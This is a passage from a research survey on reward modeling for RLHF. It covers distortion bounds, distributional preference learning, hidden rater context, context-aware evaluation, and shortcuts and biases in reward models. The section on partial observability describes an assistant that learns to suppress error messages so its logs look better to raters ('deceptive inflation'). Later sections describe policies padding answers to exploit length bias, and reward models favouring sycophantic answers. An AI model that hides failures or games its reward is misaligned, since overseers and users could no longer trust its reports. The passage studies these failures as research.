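The proof assumes that a rater with a slight preference always votes for it. If raters are less reliable when the difference is small, their votes carry some information about the strength of their preferences. Suppose each user in the grant example chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. High-income users, who lose only 1 unit, would vote to leave the grant out σ(1) = 73% of the time, while low-income users would almost always vote to include it. The answer without the grant would then win 58% of comparisons instead of 80%, and its lead would shrink from 1.39 to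 0.34. If every utility difference were divided by 10, making the votes noisier, the answer that mentions the grant would win 53% of the time and the ranking would be right.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much can go wrong under this assumption. They divide the highest achievable average utility by the average utility of the trained policy and call the worst case over all populations the distortion. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter k sets how reliably raters vote for what they prefer. If each person gives one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least

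(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)),

even with unlimited people. At k = 5, a rater choosing between the best and worst possible outputs picks the best 99.3% of the time, and the bound is 2.5. No method can then guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable utility. As k approaches zero the bound approaches 1, which means no unavoidable loss. This matches the grant example, where noisier votes gave a better ranking.

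Standard RLHF's guarantee is worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the starting policy, its distortion is at least about k, or roughly twice the minimum when k is large. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. If the two outputs in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper bound. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the policy directly on pairwise preferences instead of on a score, achieves the minimum for large k. These are worst cases across all possible populations, and Gölz and colleagues do not measure how much utility existing chatbots lose.

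### Distributional preference learning

A single score can hide disagreement, so Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning (DPL), in which a reward model predicts a range of scores for each output. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Both train on ordinary comparisons, with no information about the hidden context.

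In the mean-and-variance version, the probability that A wins is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If both are 2, it should win only 64% of the time. An output that wins and loses unpredictably against many different opponents therefore gets a large standard deviation. This spread represents disagreement in the labels, so it should remain however much data the developer collects.

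To estimate how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the explained variance,

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances).

A value near 1 means that the prompt and output account for most of the variation in utility, while a lower value means that more of the variation comes from something outside the input.

They tested DPL on HH-RLHF, with the labeling objective as the hidden context. The original labels were unsuitable because a reward model could infer the objective from the prompt. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behavior, while most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of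 the time, similar to the agreement between researchers and raters in the original dataset.

The table shows the explained variance for reward models based on Llama 2 7B.

| Training labels | Mean-and-variance version | Ten-score version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, combining the objectives lowered the explained variance (r²), so DPL detected the hidden context without labels for it. But the ten-score version gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same value the other version gave for the combined data. A developer therefore could not tell from one dataset's r² whether hidden context was a problem. The measure is more useful for comparing datasets using the same kind of model. The relabeling also made the context harder to infer, so hidden context probably had a smaller effect in the original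 data.

An ordinary reward model trained on combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels sometimes scored a harmful answer above a refusal, apparently because the harmful answer was more helpful. Training on harmlessness labels alone nearly eliminated these errors, but the resulting model judged helpfulness no better than chance.

DPL allows a more cautious score than the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each output by the value its utility should exceed 99% of the time. Harmful answers tended to have a wide spread, because they did well on one objective and badly on the other, so their cautious scores were low. Compared with the ordinary reward model, this cut the errors by about half in the ten-score version and by about a fifth in the mean-and-variance version, though with only 187 test pairs, the smaller reduction could be due to chance. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about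 2 percentage points. The reduction in errors depended on using the cautious score, since ranking by the DPL means produced somewhat more errors than the ordinary reward model did.

Cautious scoring suits cases where disagreement is a sign of danger, but it would make the ranking worse in the grant example. Mentioning the grant is worth −1 to most users and +10 to the rest, so its low-end score is −1, below the 0 for leaving it out. The impossibility result also applies to DPL. If the only data is an 80% preference for leaving the grant out, a difference in means of 0.84 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits exactly as well as a difference of 8.4 with a standard deviation of 10, and both favor leaving it out. DPL can still show a developer which outputs raters disagree about, so that someone can look into why.

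### Raters who see only part of what happened

Siththaranjan and colleagues list partial observability as a source of hidden context, meaning that the rater has information that the reward model lacks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which the policy has information that the rater lacks. This is common when a language model uses tools, because much of its work is hidden from the user. For example, a user who gives a thumbs-up to a summary of several web pages has usually not read the pages.

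Lang and colleagues assume that raters use what they can see to form a belief about what probably happened, then choose the output with the higher expected value under that belief. RLHF then trains the policy to maximize how good its behavior looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. Installing a graphics driver earns 1 point. The assistant can then try to install a second package, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. If the assistant turns off error messages during that installation, a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater would subtract another point for the concealment if they discovered it.

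Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. If the log shows only the driver, the assistant either stopped there, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values this log at −2. An openly logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the rater prefers the log that omits the failure, and hiding errors becomes the best way to earn a high score.

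| Assistant's behavior | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install both, log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install both, hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Install the driver and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The rater in this example is already quite suspicious, but honest logging would look best only if the rater believed that the probability of a silent log hiding a failure was more than 5/6. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from it. A rater who knew that the assistant always attempts the second installation and hides errors would treat every silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic.

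This failure, called deceptive inflation, occurs when the policy looks better than the best policy would and raters overestimate its performance more. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real value to stop raters from underestimating it. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, and a skeptical rater assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long, detailed log, although the rater dislikes reading it. If the rater is too trusting instead, the assistant learns to skip the installation and let the rater assume it succeeded.

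Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and the truly optimal policy is not among those that look best, any policy that looks best must show at least one of these two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification. The theorem does not give the size of the loss.

More comparisons from the same raters do not help, because the error comes from what the raters can see. A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could try to correct for them during training. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their examples with a simulated rater. Standard RLHF failed in all four, and the corrected method found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the rater's choices depend only on an average of the values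 of those two outcomes. A reward function that gives an enormous value to success with errors hidden can therefore fit the data as well as the true one. One of the three successful cases had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

All these examples have only a few possible states, and correcting for real raters would require knowing what each one believes about a complicated situation. Lang and colleagues also assume that raters calculate expected values, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. As evidence from language models, they cite 2024 work in which RLHF with time-limited human evaluators led to misleading behavior.

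Later theoretical work returns to the case where the learner lacks context. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a system that observes only a user's messages or clicks and has to infer a changing hidden state, such as the user's goal, from the history. Two conversations can end with the same message even though the user wants something different in each, and a reward model given only the last message has to score them alike. Their system estimates the probability of each hidden state and fits a Bradley-Terry model with these estimates as input.

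Zolnouri and Cayci prove a bound on the error of the learned reward that has three parts. The first shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The second comes from errors in the inferred states and remains even with unlimited comparisons, unless the model of how users behave also improves. The third is a small bias from a term that keeps the fit stable. The bound requires the inference errors to fade instead of building up over a conversation, which they guarantee only when the hidden state changes in a way that soon makes its earlier values irrelevant. A user's current goal might meet this condition, but a fixed trait, such as the family income in the grant example, does not.

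## What changes when the missing context is supplied

If a label is misleading because the rater lacked context, supplying the context should change the label. Machine translation researchers tested this before chatbots were common, and others have since run similar tests with questions put to language models.

### Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues reported that their Chinese-to-English system matched professional translators on news articles. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested whether scoring sentences separately had hidden a real difference.

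Professional translators compared a human and a machine translation of the same text and either picked the better one or called a tie. Four judged adequacy, with the Chinese source in view, and four judged fluency from the English alone. Each translator judged isolated sentences in random order and also whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Some pairs included a translation with scrambled words to catch careless raters.

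| Question | Unit | Human preferred | Tie | Machine preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Adequacy | Document | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| Fluency | Document | 50% | 29% | 22% |

The machine's lead in adequacy on single sentences was not statistically significant, but the human translators' lead on documents was. In an article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translated each sentence separately and gave the app three different names, an inconsistency that raters can't notice when they see one sentence at a time.

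The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The sentence-level adequacy figures come from only two translators, because Läubli and colleagues excluded two others who had also judged documents containing the same sentences. Agreement on adequacy was also only slightly better than chance. But the two remaining translators did shift, preferring the machine by 103 to 86 on sentences and the human by 49 to 36 on documents. The greater amount of text in a document is a weak explanation for this shift. It could turn a small human advantage in every sentence into a clear preference, but the sentence judgments leaned toward the machine.

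The dispute over parity continued. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation in translation, cites a reassessment of claims that systems had matched or surpassed people in a 2019 competition. Läubli and co-authors later published recommendations for testing such claims. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) cites those recommendations and DiscoX, a 2026 benchmark for discourse-level translation in expert fields.

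### Questions that leave out the person asking

The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure, which the question doesn't mention. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 questions from five benchmarks. It labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some questions in more than one group.

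The researchers created context by having three language models judge whether each question needed it and, if so, write follow-up questions with possible answers. For a request to plan a trip to Switzerland, one follow-up asks about the budget and offers economy, mid-range and luxury. The researchers kept the 1,881 questions that all three models thought needed context, and only the follow-ups that all three thought important. People who checked a sample judged about 76% of the follow-ups important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each follow-up so that the answers were consistent with each other. These answers describe a plausible user, who may be nothing like the person who asked the question.

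Three pairs of models answered the questions without this context. Raters then compared the answers, seeing either the question alone or the question with the context. In each setting, three people judged every pair of answers to 100 questions, and five LLM judges did the same. The table gives the percentage of questions each model won by majority vote, and the rest are ties.

| Models compared | People, no context | People, context | LLM judges, no context | LLM judges, context |
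|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

Adding context reversed the LLM judges' ranking in all three pairs, but it did not reverse the human judges' ranking in any of them. The LLM judges had rated Claude and Llama almost equally before context was added. Each human figure is based on at most 100 questions, so a modest shift could have gone undetected, but a change as large as GPT-4o's among the LLM judges would probably have been visible.

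Human verdicts reversed for two pairs of models when the models also received the context before answering. GPT-4o then beat Gemini 53 to 33. The models wrote new answers with the context, so the reversal partly reflects how well each model adapted to it.

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of raters who sided with the majority. When raters received context for the same answers, agreement rose by 8 to 11 points among LLM judges and by 3 to 5 points among people, though the increases among people were not statistically significant. People with context also had to mark whether each answer met each condition before choosing, and working through that checklist could raise agreement by itself.

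An answer written without context still suits some readers better than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default answers as more relevant to people from Western cultures and people with middle or high incomes. This resembles the grant example in the previous section, where the chatbot served the high-income majority. The evidence on income is weak, though, because Gemini's ratings had a correlation of only 0.28 with human ratings.

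### Inferring the context and judging with it

A reward model that lacks context can fail in two ways. It may guess the context wrongly, or it may judge badly even when it knows the context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate these errors. Let D(c) be the true lead of output A over output B in context c, and let D̂(c) be the lead that the reward model gives A in that context. If the true context is c and the model guesses ĉ, then

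|D(c) − D̂(ĉ)| ≤ |D(c) − D̂(c)| + |D̂(c) − D̂(ĉ)|.

The left side is the total error. On the right, the first term is the error in judging with the true context, and the second is the error from guessing the wrong context.

Suppose a chemistry student asks why bread rises, and a technical answer is 2 points better for the student than a simple one. With a description of the student in the prompt, the reward model would score the technical answer 1.5 points higher than the simple one. Without it, the model scores the answers as if a child had asked, and the technical answer comes out 1 point lower. The total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the answers and 2.5 from the wrong assumption about the reader. Adding one sentence about the reader would therefore remove most of the error, far more than improving how the model judges chemistry answers.

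A more detailed context makes judging easier, but the context itself is harder to infer. In the extreme case, where the context states which answer is best, judging would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as answering the question. Pitis and colleagues also give a version of the bound for a range of possible contexts, with mean utility across those contexts as the target. By the Borda count theorem, ordinary comparison training does not generally recover this mean.

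To measure judging separately, they built a dataset of more than 20,000 items in which the preference reverses with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first output stresses nutrition and history, the second stresses economics, and each is the right choice under one of two contexts. A reward model that ignores the context must therefore score 50%, however well it predicts preferences in general. The context is either a short criterion or a longer scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, from which the reader has to work out what matters.

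GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with its labels on 97% of the criterion items and 95% of the scenario items. Pitis and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Mistral RM, on the training items and on general preference data. The table shows percent accuracy when the input includes the context. Multifaceted Bench is another group's dataset, where a system prompt supplies the context.

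| Model | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

Existing reward models could use an explicit criterion fairly well, but they scored at least 10 points lower when they had to infer it from a scenario. Fine-tuning nearly closed that gap. However, the near-perfect scores come from test items that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the same way as the training items, and Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the test items easy to judge once the context is known. The 11-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence of a general skill.

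Real comparisons seldom come with a recorded context. For 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two outputs, which raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which output the user had chosen and wrote a context to match, accuracy reached 90.9%. A deployed system would not know the user's choice, and a context written this way may give away the answer. Still, the reward model could use a good description when it had one, and GPT-4 could not supply one from the prompt and outputs alone.

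A user's earlier choices may make the missing context easier to guess. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose outputs as each user would. Without a profile, the fine-tuned model predicted 52.8% of these choices correctly. Its accuracy rose to 63.7% with a profile that GPT-4 inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. These users are unusually easy to describe because each began as a written profile.

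### Past choices with their labels reversed

A reward model that is more accurate with context may still not follow context that conflicts with its usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena by adding an instruction to rate bad answers higher. A model that fully followed the instruction would disagree with users as often as it usually agrees with them. Mistral RM's agreement with users fell only from 77.6% to 64.8%, so it still mostly favored the better answer. The fine-tuned version fell to 51.8% and GPT-4 Turbo to 39.3%.

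*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test of reward models that receive a user's past choices. The input contained four earlier comparisons, each with one output labeled chosen and the other rejected, and the model had to predict the same user's choice between two new outputs. The researchers then swapped the labels on some of the earlier comparisons without changing any of the text. They kept only swaps after which every simulated user who fitted the altered history would make the opposite new choice. A model that used the labels correctly should therefore have changed its prediction every time, but only 14% of the predictions that were right before the swap changed.

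The models made some use of the past comparisons. On one dataset, including them raised a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, but its accuracy on new prompts was only 53.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. It raised the share of changed predictions from 7% to 9% on the same dataset and lowered it from 21% to 8% on another.

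The poor accuracy also limits what the reversal test can show. If a model predicts new choices barely better than chance, many of its correct predictions are luck, and lucky guesses need not change with the labels. The larger of the two models had only a billion parameters, and it is unknown whether a much larger reward model would also miss the swap.

Their remedy, P-TTT, writes the past choices into the reward model's weights. For each earlier comparison, it takes the vectors that the network computes at the end of the chosen and rejected outputs, and uses their difference to adjust a layer. In a simplified analysis with one such layer, the score of a new output y changes by

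constant × Σᵢ [k(chosenᵢ) − k(rejectedᵢ)] · k(y),

where k is the vector for an output and the sum runs over the past comparisons. With a positive constant, the score rises if y resembles what the user chose and falls if it resembles what the user rejected. Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of the change.

With P-TTT, 78% of predictions changed in the reversal test. The smaller model's accuracy on new prompts rose from 53.3% to 75.4% on one dataset, but only from 60.5% to 64.0% on another. Responding to the labels is evidently not enough for high accuracy, since four past choices may fit several explanations of what a user likes, and the model still has to find the right one.

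### Users judging with their own memories

The users in these tests were simulated, whereas *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied 87 people who judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Each participant assembled a profile of personal facts, preferences and recent events. A language model then answered each question twice, once with nine relevant entries from the profile and once with none. The researchers selected questions for which these memories greatly changed the answer. Participants knew their own circumstances, so their choices did not depend on somebody else's description of them.

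Participants had no general preference for the personalized answers. When the prompt told the model to use memories where relevant, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the prompt encouraged personal detail wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

The researchers then tested an existing reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, on the 291 comparisons in which participants had a clear preference. It predicted 58.8% of them from the question and answers alone. With the participant's memories in its input, it predicted 52.9%, slightly worse than the 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memories. With only 291 comparisons, that drop could be due to chance, but the model's preferences clearly changed. When given the memories, it chose the answer written with them 81% of the time, compared with 45%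 for participants. Unlike the models in the label-reversal test, this one responded strongly to the added context, but it apparently rated answers higher for any use of a memory.

A logistic regression trained on the participants' own choices did better, correctly predicting 72.8% of choices by people whose data it had not seen. Its inputs were about a dozen features of each pair of answers, some scored by a language model. It predicted 62.5% of choices using only the features about memory use and 67.0% using only the others, so both groups contributed. The largest weights were on headings and length, followed by the relevance of the memories to the question.

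Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for preferences they had first called strong and 58.6% for those they had called slight.

A reward model could predict more than 68% of choices even though repeat agreement is only 68%. Suppose a participant has a fixed preference on each pair and reports it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two reports then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a model that always predicted the fixed preference would match 80% of the reports. The same calculation for strong preferences gives about 85%, so the regression's 72.8% probably leaves more room for improvement than comparing it with 73.9% suggests.

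### Answers judged against retrieved documents

Many chatbots search for documents and base their answers on what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the documents don't contain the answer, the chatbot should say so. A reward model can't check whether that response is right unless its input includes the documents.

Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, built 4,000 training pairs for this task from an existing collection of questions, answers and web documents. Several open models answered each question from its documents, and another language model labeled the results. The preferred output addressed the question and agreed with the documents, while the rejected one failed to do at least one of these. When a document needed for the answer was missing, the preferred output was one in which the model acknowledged that it could not answer. They then trained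 scalar reward models on these pairs with the documents in the input.

On ContextualJudgeBench, a test of 2,000 such comparisons, their best model scored 75.2%. The best general-purpose scalar reward model, trained on 80,000 pairs, scored 59.7%. Nearly half of the difference came from unanswerable questions, where the general model preferred the correct refusal only 23% of the time, far below chance, compared with 82% for the new model. When Coman and colleagues trained their models without documents, accuracy fell to between 52% and 57%. They had also stopped using factual accuracy to select those training pairs, so the drop may not be due only to the missing documents.

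The same models did badly on a second benchmark with a similar purpose. The table compares the best general model with the best new one, in percent.

| Reward model | ContextualJudgeBench | RAG-RewardBench | RAG-RewardBench, documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-Skywork (27B) | 59.7 | 74.1 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-Small-RAGferee (24B) | 75.2 | 61.5 | 67.9 |

Removing the documents made the specialized model more accurate. Coman and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, which is entirely synthetic and, in their view, mostly tests general answer quality. That may be partly right, but the documents must have been of some use, because all four general models lost 3 to 5 points without them. The specialized training may have taught the model a narrow way of using documents that works on one benchmark but lowers accuracy on another.

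### Preferences constructed during rating

All these experiments treat the choice made with context as closer to the truth than the choice made without it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, citing decades of behavioral research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed a preference only when asked, based on whatever the question made prominent. For instance, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". If raters work this way, a description of the user may create a preference by drawing the raters' attention to certain features.

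Existing preference data contains inconsistencies. One rater saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the chatbot, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another dataset, raters scored how harmful requests were. For pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the ratings differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 in 17%.

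Such errors may not cancel out. The less consistent raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The remaining verdicts were not necessarily better, because raters who call nearly everything harmful would also look consistent. Both datasets also use scores out of 100, and raters may be more consistent when choosing between two outputs than when giving a score.

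The objection is weak when a rater needs the context to see a checkable error in the output. Giving one app three names in a translated article is an error whether or not a rater notices it, and a claim that contradicts a retrieved document is unsupported whatever raters prefer.

This objection has more force against the experiments with invented users. A rater who reads that the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure is judging what would serve someone else, so the rater may have no prior preference to reveal. Higher agreement can't show whether the cue informs raters or merely steers them, because raters who receive the same cue will tend to agree either way. The reversal dataset has the same limitation. A score of 98.5% shows that a reward model can apply a stated criterion, but not that any real user would choose by it.

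Personal context doesn't remove the problem either. The participants in the memory study knew their own lives as well as anyone could, yet almost a third of their repeated choices differed from the original ones. Some of this may be carelessness, but agreement was also lower when preferences were slight, as we would expect if people settled close calls by whatever caught their attention that day.

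A preference formed during rating can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks one output in 75% of settings, it is often reasonable to treat this as a weak preference, as the Bradley-Terry model does. They are concerned about choices that depend on irrelevant details, such as the wording of the request or the order of the outputs, because a reward model will learn those details too.

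Developers could test for this by showing raters the same two outputs more than once, with the same facts about the user in different words or in a different order. If raters make the same choice when the wording changes but reverse it when a relevant fact changes, that would be good evidence that they are using the context. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. They leave open how many a developer needs, and whether filtering or reweighting labels based on the results produces a better reward model.

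## Surface features and other shortcuts in learned rewards

A reward model can learn the wrong reason for a preference even when the rater had all the relevant context and judged well, because the label records which output won but not why. Rewarding any feature that tends to accompany the winner therefore lowers the training loss, whether or not raters care about it.

### How a shortcut lowers the loss

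Suppose raters always prefer the correct one of two answers, and the correct answer happens to be longer in 70 of every 100 pairs. A network that could always recognize the correct answer would gain nothing from length. But suppose it can recognize the correct answer from content only 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. The best Bradley-Terry scores then use both clues, adding ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 to the answer that looks correct and ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 to the longer one. Using length lowers the average loss from 0.50 to 0.45, both in training and on held-out pairs from the same source, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal that the network relies on length.

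A policy trained on these scores can earn the 0.85 by padding its answers. At the optimum of training with a KL penalty (β = 0.1), the odds of a padded answer over an otherwise identical short one rise by a factor of almost 5,000.

The shortcut does more damage when the content is hard to judge. If the network could recognize the correct answer only 65% of the time, the lead for content would shrink to 0.62, and a long answer that looks wrong would outscore a short one that looks right. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because length would still predict the winner in 70% of them.

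In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made an early systematic study of this problem with simulated robots. Causal confusion means that a learned reward relies on features that correlate with the true reward but do not cause it. They call it reward misidentification when a reward model does well on held-out comparisons but produces a bad policy.

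In one task, a robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favor a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute one. The signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. The reward model had ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but the robot succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the reward model's accuracy was 92.8%, but the robot succeeded in only 1% of attempts, compared with 97% for a robot trained on the true reward.

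In both tasks, the learned reward gave the failed policy a higher score than the successful one, so the problem was the reward, not the reinforcement learning. On a third task, Tien and colleagues greatly improved the policy by removing irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input, although this raised held-out accuracy only slightly. Developers of language models can't easily do the same, because length, tone and formatting are part of the text the reward model has to read.

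### Scores that barely depend on the prompt

Many shortcuts, such as a confident tone, can be detected from the output without the prompt. A reward model that relied only on these would give an output the same score whatever the user had asked.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models for mathematics use the question. They scored solutions after deleting the question, replacing it with one from another problem, or changing its numbers at random. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks when the reward model picks one of n candidates. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and the results here use the last step's score.

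| Policy and reward model | Single answer | Ranked with question | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B (n = 16) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 7B (n = 16) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, outcome reward model (n = 8) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, process reward model (n = 8) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

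The reward models kept roughly 70% to 90% of the benefit of ranking when they weren't shown the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem.

The last column complicates this conclusion. A reward model that ignored the question would rank solutions equally well when given the wrong one, but with the wrong question, ranking Llama's solutions became no better than taking a single answer. Changing the numbers in a question also changed the scores considerably, especially on GSM8K, as it should, because the original solution no longer answers the altered question. The reward models evidently use the question when it is provided, and they can probably infer much of it when it is missing, since a worked solution usually repeats the given numbers and shows what is being calculated. The scores changed most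 when Xu and colleagues deleted the working and left only the final answer.

A reward model that isn't given the question can't detect when a sound solution answers a misreading of it, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. These results also don't show how reward models for chatbots behave.

One remedy is to train on pairs that a reward model cannot rank without reading the prompt. *RRM* (2024) attributes the problem to standard training, which does not separate contextual signals from "context-free artifacts", and adds training pairs that counter the artifacts. A developer can build such a pair by pairing an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different one. For a question about bread, a short answer about bread would rank above a long, well-formatted answer about taxes, which contradicts the rule that longer is better. *RRM* reports higher accuracy for the reward model and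 better policies. But the answer about taxes is easy to reject, so these pairs teach the model to recognize relevance more than to choose the better of two relevant answers.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses synthetic answers to separate attributes that cause quality from those that merely accompany it. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) represents the intention behind the prompt separately from artifacts independent of it.

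### Biases in recent reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Four were close to the best on RewardBench 2, and the fifth was a 2023 model based on DeBERTa.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A language model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, both averaging under 200 words, then rewrote the correct one to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is the original or the verbose version.

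To test for a bias against uncertainty, they used multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer. To test for sycophancy, they added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt and counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. The table gives percentages, except for the hedging column, which gives percentage points.

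| Reward model | Prefers correct solution, concise | Prefers correct solution, verbose | Accuracy lost when correct answer is hedged | Prefers user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 24 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 31 |

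The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias toward length. It could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when it was much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long outputs, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. Some of the drop may also reflect faults in the rewrites, since a solution padded to nearly three times its length can be worse to read.

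Hedging had a large effect on every newer model. Preferring a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one is reasonable, but a direct wrong answer often beats a hedged correct one too. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork Llama 8B preferred the hedged correct answer to the direct wrong one only 46% of the time.

The order of answer options within the prompt, as distinct from the order of two outputs shown to an LLM judge, also affected the scores. When the researchers moved the correct option between positions A and D in arithmetic questions, the DeBERTa model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation for the newer models was 8 to 17 points on arithmetic but only 1 to 5 on MMLU.

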